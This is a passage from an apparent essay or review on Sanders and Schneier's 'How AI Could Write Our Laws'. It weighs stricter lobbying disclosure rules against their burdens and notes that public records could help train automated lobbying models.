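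Disclosure rules have the most room for improvement. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* calls state rules a "hodgepodge" and cites a scorecard that counts nine states where lobbyists don't have to report their pay. Sanders and Schneier also want lobbyists to publish what they ask of policymakers. One objection is that a broad rule could discourage the groups that cheaper lobbying is supposed to help, because a small charity doesn't have a large firm's staff to do the paperwork. Stricter rules could also encourage more people to influence policy from jobs that don't require registration.

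Fuller disclosure would also make automated lobbying easier. In 2021, Sanders and Schneier's proposed network model lacked data on who met whom and what they asked for. If those records were public, anyone could use them to train such a model. The tradeoff still seems reasonable, because large lobbying firms can already learn from their own records, while journalists and small groups have very little data.
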